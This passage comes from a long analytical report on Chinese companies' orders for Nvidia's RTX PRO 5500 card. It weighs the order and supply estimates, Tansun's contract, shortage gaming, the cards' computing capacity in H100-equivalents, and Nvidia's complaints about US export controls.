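Tencent was considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia chips and related hardware elsewhere. If it lost access to Nvidia entirely, most of the money would go to Chinese suppliers. Some may go to Enflame, a chip designer Tencent has invested in, although Huawei should remain Tencent's largest domestic supplier. Alibaba planned to spend more on T-Head. ByteDance planned to spend more on chips of its own design while still buying from Huawei and Cambricon. None of the three had decided how much to move, because they did not know how strictly Washington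 would enforce the new rule.

One source said Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. That would buy about 400,000 RTX PRO 5500s at $11,400 each, far less than a third of the three companies' joint order. ByteDance and Alibaba may have placed most of it, or Tencent may have asked for more cards than it expected to receive.

The sources did not say that any of the companies had cancelled its RTX PRO 5500 order. Much of the money in question was for chips and services abroad, where the new rule had its main effect. With less capacity there, the companies would have even more use for an Nvidia card they could run in China.

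Chinese suppliers also probably cannot absorb the money. The same sources said that domestic production could not keep up with demand, and three of them expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to grow more slowly or shrink. One said Tencent's overall spending would probably fall in 2027. On 18 November Tencent's president, Martin Lau, had said that the US rule "sets everyone back in China". The next day Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had told investors that the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity.

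## How many cards were ordered and how many Nvidia can deliver

The number of RTX PRO 5500s that Chinese companies reportedly wanted rose from one million to more than ten million between September and December 2026. Nvidia had not yet begun commercial deliveries. The figures cover different groups of buyers and different periods, and almost all of them come from unnamed people.

### The order figures

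The first figure came in September, when The Information reported that ByteDance was considering buying about one million of the cards. China's industry ministry was still collecting companies' purchase plans at the time, according to AsiaOne's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026).

Three later reports gave figures for orders:

| Date of report | Outlet | Buyers | Cards | Value |
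|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | The Information | ByteDance, considering a purchase | About 1 million | About $11 billion at the October price |
| 20 October | Reuters | ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent | More than 3 million | More than $35 billion |
| 20 October | Reuters | All Chinese customers | More than 6 million | More than $68 billion at $11,400 each |
| Early November | Bloomberg | All Chinese customers | About 6.4 million | $70 billion |
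| 2 December | The Information | All Chinese customers | More than 10 million | More than $110 billion at $11,000 each |

Three million cards at $11,400 each would cost $34.2 billion, slightly less than Reuters' headline figure, but Reuters gave both numbers as approximations.

The price is less certain. TechRadar found the card at an American reseller for $17,999, and at that price three million cards would cost $54 billion. A Chinese shop was taking advance orders at 89,999 yuan, according to 第一财经's *豪购2万张英伟达GPU，300872，股价大涨* (2026). That is about $13,500, or $11,900 if the price includes China's 13 percent value-added tax, as shop prices there usually do. The Chinese price is fairly close to the one Reuters reported.

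Bloomberg and Reuters report roughly the same total for Chinese orders. Reuters had earlier put it at more than six million cards, which would cost at least $68.4 billion. Bloomberg's $70 billion would buy about 6.4 million at $11,000 each. Tom's Hardware compares the $70 billion with the earlier $35 billion and concludes that orders had grown, but the $35 billion covered only ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

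The December figure suggests that orders grew. 정 contrasts The Information's ten million cards with the six million Reuters had reported. If both figures were right, Chinese customers ordered about four million more cards in six weeks. By then they knew Nvidia was rationing the card, and in mid-November the US government restricted their access to chips in other countries. Either the rationing or the restrictions could have led them to ask for more. The Information's sources may also have counted buyers or resellers that Reuters' sources left out.

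### From an order to a sale

A company can order cards long before it owes any money for them. An order may be a request that the supplier hasn't accepted. A contract binds both sides, though it can include conditions that let one of them withdraw. The buyer may pay a deposit when it signs and the rest when the goods are ready. Nvidia generally records revenue only when it hands over the goods.

The terms of the three companies' orders are not public, and Nvidia had told customers that it could not guarantee delivery. Some accounts still describe the orders as if money had changed hands. Stan writes that the companies "are paying" about $11,400 per card, and Tom's Hardware says they spent $35 billion. The Reuters text carried by BNN Bloomberg instead describes orders for cards "priced at" about $11,400, with a "potential combined value" of more than $35 billion.

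Orders for Nvidia chips can far exceed sales, as two earlier products show. Beijing told Chinese companies to cancel their orders for the RTX 6000D, according to Bloomberg's *China Orders Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says (2)* (2025). The licensed Hopper chips Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to October 2026 would be less than 5 percent of the H200s that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered for the year.

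### Tansun's contract for 20,000 cards

The best-documented purchase is a much smaller contract for 20,000 RTX PRO 5500s. Its main terms are in *关于签订日常经营合同的公告* (2026), a stock-exchange filing published on 13 October by Tansun Technology (天阳科技), a Shenzhen-listed company that mainly supplies software and consulting to banks.

Tansun is buying the cards from a seller it calls "Company X" in its filing, not directly from Nvidia. It withheld the seller's name as a trade secret. Tansun had done no similar business with the seller in the previous three years.

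The contract took effect when both companies had stamped it. Tansun must then make an advance payment, which counts towards the last batch. It pays for each batch after inspecting the cards but before the seller ships them. If Tansun is more than 30 days late with a payment, the seller can end the contract and keep the advance. Tansun also owes compensation if it returns cards midway or fails to collect them.

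Tansun has a firm obligation to buy, but the seller has to deliver only if Nvidia does. The seller owes compensation for late delivery unless it can show that the manufacturer caused the delay. If the manufacturer's actions make delivery impossible, the contract ends and the seller only has to return Tansun's money.

Besides the possibility of late or incomplete deliveries, Tansun warned investors that the cards might not perform as expected.

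The filing does not give the price. Estimates in the Chinese press were:

- 1.6 to 2.4 billion yuan, from 第一财经, which assumed a price between those of the RTX PRO 5000 and the RTX PRO 6000
- more than 2 billion yuan, from 财联社's *A股公司购买2万张英伟达GPU，最新回应* (2026)
- about 2 billion yuan, from 证券时报's *天阳科技拟采购2万张英伟达GPU产品 用于AI应用推理等*

At Reuters' price of $11,400, the 20,000 cards Tansun signed for would cost $228 million, or about 1.5 billion yuan. Even that is three times the 508 million yuan in cash that Tansun held at the end of June, according to 财联社. Tansun did not have all the money when it signed, and it plans to combine its own money with bank credit and leasing finance. It told investors that the long delivery period would give it time to raise the funds, and that it could reuse money from one batch to the next.

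Tansun may not be the final user of the cards. It has been building a second business renting computing power to internet companies and AI developers. The contract says that if the manufacturer carries out an audit, Tansun must supply a copy of its contract with the end user, provided the end user agrees. This clause would make little sense if Tansun planned to use all the cards itself.

The Chinese total may count some demand twice. An internet company might order cards for its own servers and also agree to rent capacity from a company like Tansun, in case its own order falls through. Both companies' orders would count towards the total, although the internet company may need only one of them.

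A listed company can also benefit from announcing a large Nvidia purchase, however many cards it eventually receives. Tansun first announced the deal on the messaging app WeChat, just before the market opened on 9 October, and its shares rose sharply that day. On 17 October the Shenzhen exchange sent Tansun and its board secretary a supervisory letter. 金融界's *天阳科技收深交所监管函，公司公众号披露英伟达采购信息不准确不完整* (2026) reports that the exchange objected because the post did not explain what the cards were for or how uncertain the contract was, and could have misled investors. Tansun had published its filing only after regulators pressed it to. 臧晓松's *天阳科技蹭“英伟达”热点 收到交易所监管函* (2026) describes the post as an attempt to take advantage of the excitement about Nvidia.

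The contract is evidence of demand, but its 20,000 cards are only about 0.3 percent of the six million in Reuters' report. It also doesn't show what ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent agreed to. They are much more important customers and could probably negotiate better terms, though Nvidia's warning applied to them too.

### The supply figures

The supply estimates range from tens of thousands of cards to six million, in large part because they cover different periods and customers.

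| Figure | Source | Period | Number of cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly 1 percent of Chinese orders | Bloomberg, early November | The next few months | About 64,000 for China |
| 5 to 10 percent of requests | Reuters, 20 October | Not clear | 300,000 to 600,000 for China, if it applies to all six million |
| 500,000 a quarter for China | No clear source | Each quarter | 2 million a year for China |
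| At most 3 million | Reuters, 20 October | 2027 | Up to 3 million worldwide |
| 6 million | The Information, 2 December | The next one to two years | 3 to 6 million a year, apparently worldwide |

The lowest estimate covers only the start of deliveries. According to Tom's Hardware, Bloomberg's sources expected "some tens of thousands" of cards over the next few months. Radar Digital's *Nvidia: China expected to receive only 1% of 6 million RTX chips* (2026) gives the period as four months, ending in early 2027. Nvidia planned to send only samples before January, so commercial deliveries would cover at most about two of those months. If Nvidia made three million cards in 2027 at a steady rate, 64,000 would take about eight days. The 1 percent figure therefore implies a slow start, but Nvidia could still deliver many more cards later in 2027.

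The estimate of 5 to 10 percent is harder to interpret. If it covered all of 2027 and Nvidia reached its maximum of three million cards, China would get 300,000 to 600,000. That would leave at least 2.4 million for the rest of the world, which seems like a lot for an expensive workstation card when customers outside China can also buy better chips for AI.

There are two more plausible readings. Nvidia may have been describing only its first allocation, with more cards to follow. The estimate would then fit a supply of 500,000 cards a quarter, which is about 8 percent of six million. Or three million may be a theoretical maximum that Nvidia did not expect to reach. Reuters attributes the two figures to different people, who may not have been describing the same plan.

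The figure of 500,000 a quarter is the least well documented in the table. At that rate, China would get two million cards a year, or two thirds of the maximum that Reuters reported for the whole world. That is possible, given how much of the demand is Chinese, but it conflicts with the 5 to 10 percent estimate if that estimate applies to the full year.

The Information's figure of six million cards matches Reuters' maximum of three million a year if Nvidia makes them over two years. If Nvidia makes them in one year, the two reports conflict, unless the company raised its production plans between October and December. It had reason to, since orders reportedly rose by about four million in that time. Even if all six million cards went to China, they would fill at most 60 percent of the reported Chinese orders.

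### What limits production

Reuters' sources expected Rubin to take up much of Nvidia's TSMC capacity from 2027. TSMC makes Rubin's processors with a 3-nanometre process and the RTX PRO 5500's GB202 chip with an older process from its 5-nanometre generation, so the two products don't compete for exactly the same production lines. But TSMC can use many of the same machines for both processes, and it has converted some 5-nanometre capacity to 3-nanometre production. Nvidia also has to decide where to spend its money and engineering effort, and a Rubin accelerator sells for several times as much as a workstation card.

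The size of the GB202 gives a rough idea of how much capacity the orders would need. TSMC makes chips on round silicon wafers 300 millimetres across. After allowing for incomplete chips at the edge, a wafer has room for about 70 chips of 750 square millimetres. If every chip were usable, the reported quantities would require:

- for 3 million cards: 3,000,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 43,000 wafers
- for 10 million cards: 10,000,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 143,000 wafers

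The real numbers would be higher because some chips have too many defects to use even in a card that needs only 170 of their 192 SMs.

Nvidia could also divert chips from its other products. The GeForce RTX 5090 uses the same chip but launched at only $1,999, so Nvidia would presumably earn far more by putting the chip on an RTX PRO 5500. This may let Nvidia make more of the PRO cards without ordering many more wafers, though gamers would then find the RTX 5090 even harder to buy.

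The RTX PRO 5500 is easier to make than an AI accelerator in that it needs neither HBM nor the advanced packaging that connects HBM to a processor, both of which have repeatedly limited Nvidia's output of data-centre chips. But it needs a lot of GDDR7. Each card has 28 modules, so three million cards need 84 million modules and ten million need 280 million. The 84 gigabytes on one card would be enough for two and a half RTX 5090s.

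Only three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make GDDR7 in large quantities. They also make HBM and ordinary server memory, and since late 2025 AI companies have bought so much of both that other kinds of memory have become scarce. A shortage of GDDR7 could therefore limit production even if TSMC had capacity to spare. It is not publicly known how many modules Nvidia has secured for the RTX PRO 5500.

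New capacity would also take months to produce more cards. An advanced chip spends about three months in TSMC's factory, and Nvidia's partners then test it and mount it on a card. If Nvidia had ordered more wafers as soon as it saw the demand in October, the extra cards would probably not have reached customers before early spring.

### Whether samples have shipped

Nvidia had scheduled the first samples for December 2026. On 9 October its website still listed the card as coming soon, according to 第一财经. Customers could order the card from the American reseller in November, but the listing does not show that the shop had any in stock.

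The best evidence that some cards had reached China by early December is indirect. 정 describes early pretraining tests by ByteDance and other companies, which must have received samples by then if they ran the tests on the RTX PRO 5500 itself and not on a similar card. Nvidia had not publicly confirmed any deliveries.

### Why buyers order more than they need

*The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) describes a practice it calls rationing and shortage gaming. When a product is scarce, a supplier often gives each customer the same percentage of its order, so customers who expect this order more than they need. When the shortage ends, they cancel the excess, and the supplier learns that much of the demand was never real.

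For example, Hewlett-Packard could not make enough LaserJet III printers and rationed them among its resellers, whose orders then surged. Managers could not tell how many of those orders reflected real customer demand. Once Hewlett-Packard lifted the limits, many resellers cancelled their orders, and the company lost millions of dollars on excess stock and unnecessary capacity.

The incentive is easy to see with two companies, A and B. Each needs 100 cards, but the supplier has only 100 in total and divides them in proportion to the orders. A then receives

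100 × A's order ÷ (A's order + B's order).

If both order what they need, each receives 50. If A orders 300 and B still orders 100, A receives 100 × 300 ÷ 400 = 75 cards and B receives 25. B can recover its share by ordering 300 as well:

| A orders | B orders | A receives | B receives | Total orders | Share of orders filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 200 | 50% |
| 300 | 100 | 75 | 25 | 400 | 25% |
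| 300 | 300 | 50 | 50 | 600 | 17% |

When both companies inflate their orders, each still receives 50 cards, the same as if both had been honest. But their orders now total 600 cards, although they need only 200, so the supplier appears to be filling a sixth of demand when it is meeting half.

If B then orders 300, A can get 75 cards again by ordering 900. In theory, the orders keep growing until a larger order becomes costly or the supplier refuses it. In *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Capacity Allocation Games with the Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Chen, Su and Zhao, 2012), paid volunteers played a game of this kind. They ordered more than they needed, but much less than the theory for perfectly rational players predicted.

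A supplier can remove the incentive to inflate orders by changing how it divides its stock. It could offer every customer an equal share, so that A and B would each receive 50 cards however many they ordered, or it could allocate cards according to past purchases. *Capacity Choice and Allocation* (Cachon and Lariviere, 1999) showed that some allocation rules lead buyers to order exactly what they need, while many common ones encourage inflated orders. It also found that rules that allow inflated orders can lead the supplier to build more capacity. Buyers as a group may therefore benefit from exaggerating if it persuades Nvidia to make more cards.

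Nvidia has not published how it allocates the RTX PRO 5500. Telling partners to expect a percentage of their requests sounds like proportional allocation. Even if Nvidia uses another method, customers who heard that figure could easily conclude that larger orders would get them more cards. Nvidia may give less weight to requests that look unrealistic. In February 2024 Huang told investors that the company tried to allocate its chips fairly and to avoid sending them to customers whose data centres weren't ready.

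The cost of over-ordering also depends on the contract. A buyer on Tansun's terms would lose its advance payment if it could not pay for all the cards. A company that can cancel without a penalty risks very little. While the shortage lasts, a buyer with too many cards could probably resell them or rent them out. The price of the RTX 6000D in China doubled after Nvidia stopped making it.

Buyers can also inflate the total by placing the same order with several suppliers. Nvidia sells many of its cards through server makers and distributors, so a company that needs 100 cards can order 100 from each of three suppliers, buy from the first that can supply them and cancel the other two orders. *The Impact of Duplicate Orders on Demand Estimation and Capacity Investment* (Armony and Plambeck, 2005) showed that a manufacturer that doesn't recognise the duplicates will overestimate demand.

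### What the totals say about demand and deliveries

There is no direct proof that ByteDance, Alibaba or Tencent inflated its order, but Tencent's budget suggests that it might have. A third of the joint order would cost about 76 billion yuan, two and a half times the minimum of 30 billion that Tencent had reportedly planned to spend on Nvidia chips in 2027. Tencent may have ordered less than a third, but a company that expects to receive only 10 percent of its order can safely order more than it could afford.

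Inflated orders would make the shortage look worse than it is. If Chinese customers ordered three times what they needed, they needed only two million of the six million cards in October. Nvidia could then supply all of those from its maximum production of three million, even after selling a million cards elsewhere. Buyers would cancel many of the remaining orders once they felt sure of their supply.

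There is also good reason to think that much of the demand is real. Chinese companies were paying several times the normal price for smuggled accelerators, so they clearly lacked computing power. Their need is also more flexible than the fixed 100 cards in the example. A cloud company with more cards can offer longer answers or serve more customers, and it would probably find a use for many of them at $11,400 each. Shortage gaming could explain why orders grew from six to ten million after Nvidia's warning, but the new US limits on renting chips abroad also gave companies a real reason to want more cards in China.

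For estimating deliveries, the supply figures are more useful than the orders. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent accounted for about half of the six million cards in Reuters' report. If they also receive half of the cards that Nvidia sends to China, the estimates imply:

| Assumption about supply to China | Cards for the three companies |
|---|---|
| 1 percent of orders by early 2027 | About 32,000 |
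| 5 to 10 percent of orders during 2027 | 150,000 to 300,000 |
| 500,000 cards a quarter during 2027 | About 1 million |
| All 3 million cards that Nvidia can make in 2027 | About 1.5 million |

The last line is an upper limit, since Nvidia already sells the card in other countries. A total of between 150,000 and one million cards by the end of 2027 fits the reports best. The lower end is more likely if the warning of 5 to 10 percent covered the whole year, and the upper end if it covered only the first deliveries. Nvidia could exceed this range if, within a single year, it makes the six million cards The Information reported.

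## How much computing capacity the cards would add in China

Three million RTX PRO 5500s would add roughly as much AI computing capacity as 0.9 to 1.25 million H100s, the data-centre accelerators Nvidia introduced in 2022. That is about as much as all the Ascend 910B and 910C chips Huawei had sold by March 2026. A delivery of 300,000 cards, which better fits the reports about supply, would add about as much as one large Chinese data centre.

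### Converting the cards into H100-equivalents

The number of chips is a poor guide to capacity, because one B300 can do as much arithmetic as about eight RTX PRO 5500s. Analysts therefore often use H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same performance. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, both calculate this by dividing a chip's peak speed for 8-bit numbers by the H100's.

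Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. The RTX PRO 5500 has no official rating, but it performs just under 600 trillion if Nvidia slowed it to the export limit for workstation cards. By arithmetic speed, one card is then worth

600 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 0.30 H100e.

If Nvidia left the tensor cores at full speed, the result would be 0.40 to 0.46.

The same division works for memory bandwidth. The standard H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second, so one card is worth

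1,398 ÷ 3,350 ≈ 0.42 H100e.

The two answers differ because, relative to the H100, the US limits are stricter on arithmetic than on memory bandwidth. The workstation limit of 4,800 is 30 percent of the H100's TPP, while the reported bandwidth limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second is 42 percent of its bandwidth. Measured against the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but faster memory, the RTX PRO 5500 scores about 0.3 on both arithmetic and memory bandwidth.

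Memory bandwidth is usually the better measure for inference because it limits how fast a model can generate its answer. Arithmetic speed matters more when prompts are long and answers are short, as with many programming agents. The card can also do 4-bit arithmetic at twice its 8-bit speed, which the H100 can't. If an operator's models work well enough with 4-bit arithmetic, each card would provide about 0.6 H100e when processing prompts.

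### Four possible deliveries

The table covers four cases: 60,000 cards (about 1 percent of the Chinese orders reported in October), 300,000 (5 percent of those orders), three million (the three companies' joint order) and six million (all the Chinese orders reported in October).

| Cards | H100e by arithmetic | H100e by bandwidth | Power for the cards | Power with servers and cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
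| 60,000 | 18,000 | 25,000 | 36 MW | About 60 MW |
| 300,000 | 91,000 | 125,000 | 180 MW | About 300 MW |
| 3 million | 910,000 | 1.25 million | 1.8 GW | About 3 GW |
| 6 million | 1.8 million | 2.5 million | 3.6 GW | About 6 GW |

By a rough calculation, three million cards could write up to 78 trillion tokens a day with a 70-billion-parameter model. This assumes a full batch of long conversations, with which one card can write at most about 300 tokens per second. ByteDance's Doubao models processed more than 50 trillion tokens a day in December 2025, though that figure probably includes prompts, which take much less time per token than output. The cards' real output would also be well below the maximum, since traffic falls at night.

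### Electricity

Nvidia lists the card's power consumption as "up to 600 W", so three million cards draw at most

3,000,000 × 600 watts = 1.8 gigawatts.

The last column of the table assumes that the rest of the servers and the network add a third to the cards' power, and that cooling and electrical losses add a quarter to the new total. That makes 1,000 watts per card. Actual consumption could be lower, because a card that is waiting for its memory doesn't need full power.

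Even three million cards, drawing 3 gigawatts all year, would use about 26 terawatt-hours. That would add only about a quarter of 1 percent to China's annual electricity use, which is more than 10,000 terawatt-hours. Yew and Wen (2026) argue in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that China could narrow the AI gap with the United States partly because it is expanding its power supply rapidly. Finding enough buildings with suitable grid connections and cooling would probably be harder than generating the power.

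The workstation cards need much more electricity than an H100e count suggests. About 910,000 H100s would match the arithmetic speed of three million RTX PRO 5500s, and at 700 watts each they would draw 0.64 gigawatts, about a third as much as the RTX PRO 5500s. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and with the same allowance for servers and cooling, the RTX PRO 5500s would cost about $2.1 billion a year to run and the H100s about $740 million. The difference is large but would not rule out the purchase, since the cards themselves cost more than $34 billion.

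### Comparison with capacity in China and the United States

The table ranks the four cases among estimates of existing capacity, all by arithmetic speed.

| Capacity | H100e |
|---|---|
| **60,000 RTX PRO 5500s** | 18,000 |
| Huawei's Horinger site, November 2026 | 81,000 |
| **300,000 RTX PRO 5500s** | 91,000 |
| One year of Huawei's 910C sales | About 550,000 |
| **3 million RTX PRO 5500s** | 910,000 |
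| All Huawei 910B and 910C sales to March 2026 | About 920,000 |
| Foreign capacity that China uses remotely, 2026 | About 1 million |
| Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre | About 1.1 million |
| **6 million RTX PRO 5500s** | 1.8 million |
| All AI chips in China, end of 2025 | Roughly 2 million |
| All AI chips in the United States, end of 2025 | Roughly 11 million |

Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity for Epoch AI in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They identified the cooling equipment in satellite images and calculated how much heat it could remove, which indicates how much power the computers can use. They then used Huawei's sales to infer which chips were probably inside, assuming that a chip goes into service four months after its sale.

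Cottier and Bye concluded that about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs were running at Horinger. Together these chips are equivalent to 81,000 H100e, or about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. The estimate has a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. They found only two other Chinese sites that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

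So 300,000 RTX PRO 5500s would have slightly more arithmetic speed than Horinger and would need more electricity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power of the site's computing equipment at 170 megawatts, while the cards and their servers would draw up to 240 megawatts. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028. Matching that would take about 465,000 RTX PRO 5500s.

Huawei's total output is harder to estimate. Cottier and Bye cite estimates that it had sold 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs by the end of March 2026, and they count a 910C as 0.76 H100e. A 910C combines two processors like the one in a 910B, so a 910B should count for about half as much. Together, those sales would come to about 920,000 H100e. Huawei sold most of the 910Cs in about five quarters, or roughly 725,000 chips (550,000 H100e) a year. At that rate, three million RTX PRO 5500s would add as much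 computing capacity as about 20 months of 910C sales, and 300,000 would add as much as two months of sales.

Huawei can't easily make up a shortfall by producing more, partly because it is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and will still have 11 times as much in 2028. The RTX PRO 5500 comes with GDDR7 memory, which Chinese manufacturers don't have to supply. Three million cards would have 252 million gigabytes of memory, more than twice as much as the 907,000 910Cs.

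The H200 would have added much more computing capacity. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that China's own chipmakers could not match the computing power of three million H200s before 2028 or 2029. Three million RTX PRO 5500s would have less than a third of the arithmetic speed of that many H200s.

The figures for whole countries are much rougher. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips sold worldwide came to more than 15 million H100e. In its 2025 data on large AI clusters, the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power and China about 15 percent. Applying those shares to 15 million gives about 11 million H100e for the United States and 2.3 million for China. The cluster data covered only part of the world's capacity, and China's share may have fallen since because Nvidia can't sell its newest chips there. But Huawei's sales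 alone account for about 0.9 million H100e, so a Chinese total of around two million is plausible.

By this estimate, three million cards would raise China's capacity by about 40 percent, 300,000 by 4 percent and 60,000 by less than 1 percent. The true percentages would be lower, because China has added chips since the end of 2025 and Nvidia would deliver most of the cards in 2027.

Even three million cards would do little to close China's computing gap with the United States. They would have about 80 percent of the arithmetic speed of Colossus 2, a single American site. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce only about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. If Huawei produces around 550,000 H100 equivalents a year, that ratio puts Nvidia's output at around 14 million. Three million RTX PRO 5500s would equal less than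 a month of that output.

Chinese companies also use chips in other countries. ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reported in October 2026 that China's remote access to foreign cloud services amounted to about one million H100s that year and would reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast predates the US restrictions of November. If those restrictions prevented all of the expected growth, China would need about six million RTX PRO 5500s to replace the lost arithmetic speed, and those cards would be much worse for training.

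### Where the conversion misleads

An H100-equivalent (H100e) measures the capacity of a chip working alone. When eight chips share a 70-billion-parameter model, H100s would process a long prompt more than five times as fast as RTX PRO 5500s, because the H100 has the same fast links as the H200. For this task, each RTX PRO 5500 is worth only about 0.19 H100e, and three million are worth about 560,000 H100e.

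For small models, the conversion probably understates the cards' capacity. The RTX PRO 6000 converts to about 0.5 H100e, yet it beat the H100 in CloudRift's tests of models that fit on one chip. The RTX PRO 5500 should reach at least 60 percent of the RTX PRO 6000's performance, so for such models three million cards could replace 1.8 million H100s or more. The same delivery can therefore provide three times as much capacity to a company that runs small models as to one that has to split a large model across eight cards.

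Converting the cards to H100-equivalents is least useful for judging whether China could train the largest models. Comparing their total with Colossus 2 gives almost no indication of whether China could train a similar model. Colossus 2 has its chips at one site, where they can work on the same model, while Chinese buyers would spread three million cards among many companies and buildings. Even 10,000 of the cards in one cluster could be idle most of the time when training a 70-billion-parameter model, waiting for data from the network.

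The cards could still help with training indirectly. A company that runs its chatbot on RTX PRO 5500s can move its H200s or Huawei systems from inference to training. How much this helps depends on how many better chips the company now uses for inference. ByteDance and Tencent have few H200s in mainland China, so the chips they could free up there would probably be mostly Huawei chips, older Nvidia models such as the H20, or, in ByteDance's case, Cambricon chips.

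## Nvidia's claim that the export controls are outdated

When news of the order broke in October 2026, Stan reported in a headline that Nvidia blamed "outdated" US export controls. In a statement a month earlier, Nvidia had blamed both "outdated US export controls" that covered gaming products "released nearly half a decade ago" and China's own limits on imports, which the headline did not mention.

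Neither half of Nvidia's claim explains why the company could not promise to deliver the RTX PRO 5500. Nvidia considered the card exempt from the US controls, and Beijing had signalled that it would tolerate purchases, but Nvidia planned to make too few. The controls do explain why Chinese companies wanted so many workstation cards. With free access to the B300, they would hardly have ordered three million.

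Nvidia's tone had changed by mid-November. Jensen Huang had resigned while facing allegations of affairs with two employees and an alleged Chinese spy, AsiaOne reports. Harvey Jones, the company's first chair, then said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story. At the end of the month, Nvidia said in the press release *NVIDIA Announces Expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance Programs* that it would strengthen oversight of how its technology is sold and used. By then, the public debate had shifted to whether the United States was doing enough to keep advanced chips out of China, according to PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip* (2026).

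Nvidia was arguing against the export controls before the scandal, though, and its argument does not depend on who runs the company. Nvidia makes four claims: the limits now cover old consumer products, they have made Nvidia lose the Chinese market, they give that market to Huawei, and sales would keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software.

### Old gaming cards

The limit for gaming cards has been a TPP of 4,800 since October 2023. In September 2026, the oldest GeForce card above that limit was the RTX 4090, which Nvidia released in October 2022. The card was almost four years old, so "nearly half a decade" somewhat overstated its age.

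The table gives the TPP of Nvidia's top gaming card and a cheaper model in each of three generations, calculated from the company's published speeds.

| Release | Top card | TPP | Cheaper card | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | RTX 3090 | 2,272 | RTX 3080 | 1,904 |
| 2022 | RTX 4090 | 5,285 | RTX 4080 | 3,119 |
| 2025 | RTX 5090 | 6,704 | RTX 5080 | 3,602 |

Only the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 exceed the limit. The RTX 4090 was Nvidia's best gaming card and only a year old when BIS introduced the limit, so the rule covered a top product from the start rather than gradually coming to cover ordinary ones.

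The complaint could become more accurate. A successor to the RTX 5080 would cross the limit if it were a third faster. The RTX 4080 was 64 percent faster than the RTX 3080, but the RTX 5080 was only 15 percent faster than the RTX 4080, so this may happen in the next generation or the one after. Nvidia would then need a slower Chinese version of a card that many more people buy.

The US government has faced the same problem before. In the 1990s it controlled computer exports by speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). By 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, exceeded the control threshold of 2,000 MTOPS for a group of countries that included China, and Apple used this in its advertising. Washington raised the threshold repeatedly, to 190,000 MTOPS by 2002.

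It did so largely because many manufacturers sold such computers, so a US limit did little to keep them from anyone. A similar argument supports Nvidia, though the company did not make it in its statement. By Huawei's specifications, the Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,500, two and a half times the limit for gaming cards. The rule therefore stops Nvidia from selling Chinese customers a chip that is slower than one they can buy at home. But they can't buy nearly enough of the Huawei chips, and there was no comparable shortage of desktop computers in the 1990s.

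### Nvidia's share of the Chinese market

Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. In October of that year, he said it was zero. A Reuters article published by BNN Bloomberg repeats the claim, describing a fall from near monopoly to effectively nothing.

Nvidia's accounts broadly support him for 2025. The company sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter to April. It sold none to Chinese customers in the next quarter and about $50 million worth in the quarter after that.

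By October 2026 the claim was out of date. Nvidia had just sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in a single quarter. That was more than half of its average quarterly revenue from all products in China, including Hong Kong, in the year to January 2025, which was about $4.3 billion. Nvidia then stopped the shipments, so Huang's "zero" was probably accurate again for data-centre accelerators.

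His argument about the cause was weaker. Washington stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 but relented in July, and from then on Beijing did most of the blocking. It discouraged purchases of the H20, told large companies to cancel their orders for the RTX 6000D and held up the H200. Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025) attributes Nvidia's exclusion to both the US restrictions and the worsening AI race between the two countries. Huang made a similar point at the time, telling reporters in London that Washington and Beijing "have larger agendas to work out", according to The Express Tribune's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia caught in 'larger agendas' of US-China clash* (2025).

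Beijing was partly reacting to Washington, so it is hard to divide the blame exactly. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that America was not selling China even its third-best chips and that it wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders found the remarks insulting and that regulators then moved against the H20. According to Fortune (2025), Chinese officials were also asking whether Nvidia discriminated against Chinese customers when it complied with US export controls. Nvidia warned investors that Beijing could also use an existing antitrust investigation to put pressure on the company. If obeying American law can get a company into trouble in China, the US controls are responsible for some of the damage from Beijing's measures.

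Still, looser US rules alone would not have restored Nvidia's old market share. The clearest evidence is that China kept out large shipments of the H200 even though the US had approved the chip.

Huang's figure covers only data-centre chips sold in China, so it also leaves out much of what Chinese companies use. It excludes smuggled servers and the B300s that ByteDance rents in Malaysia. It presumably excludes workstation cards too, although a delivery of even 300,000 RTX PRO 5500s would bring Nvidia $3.4 billion.

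### Whether the controls help Huawei

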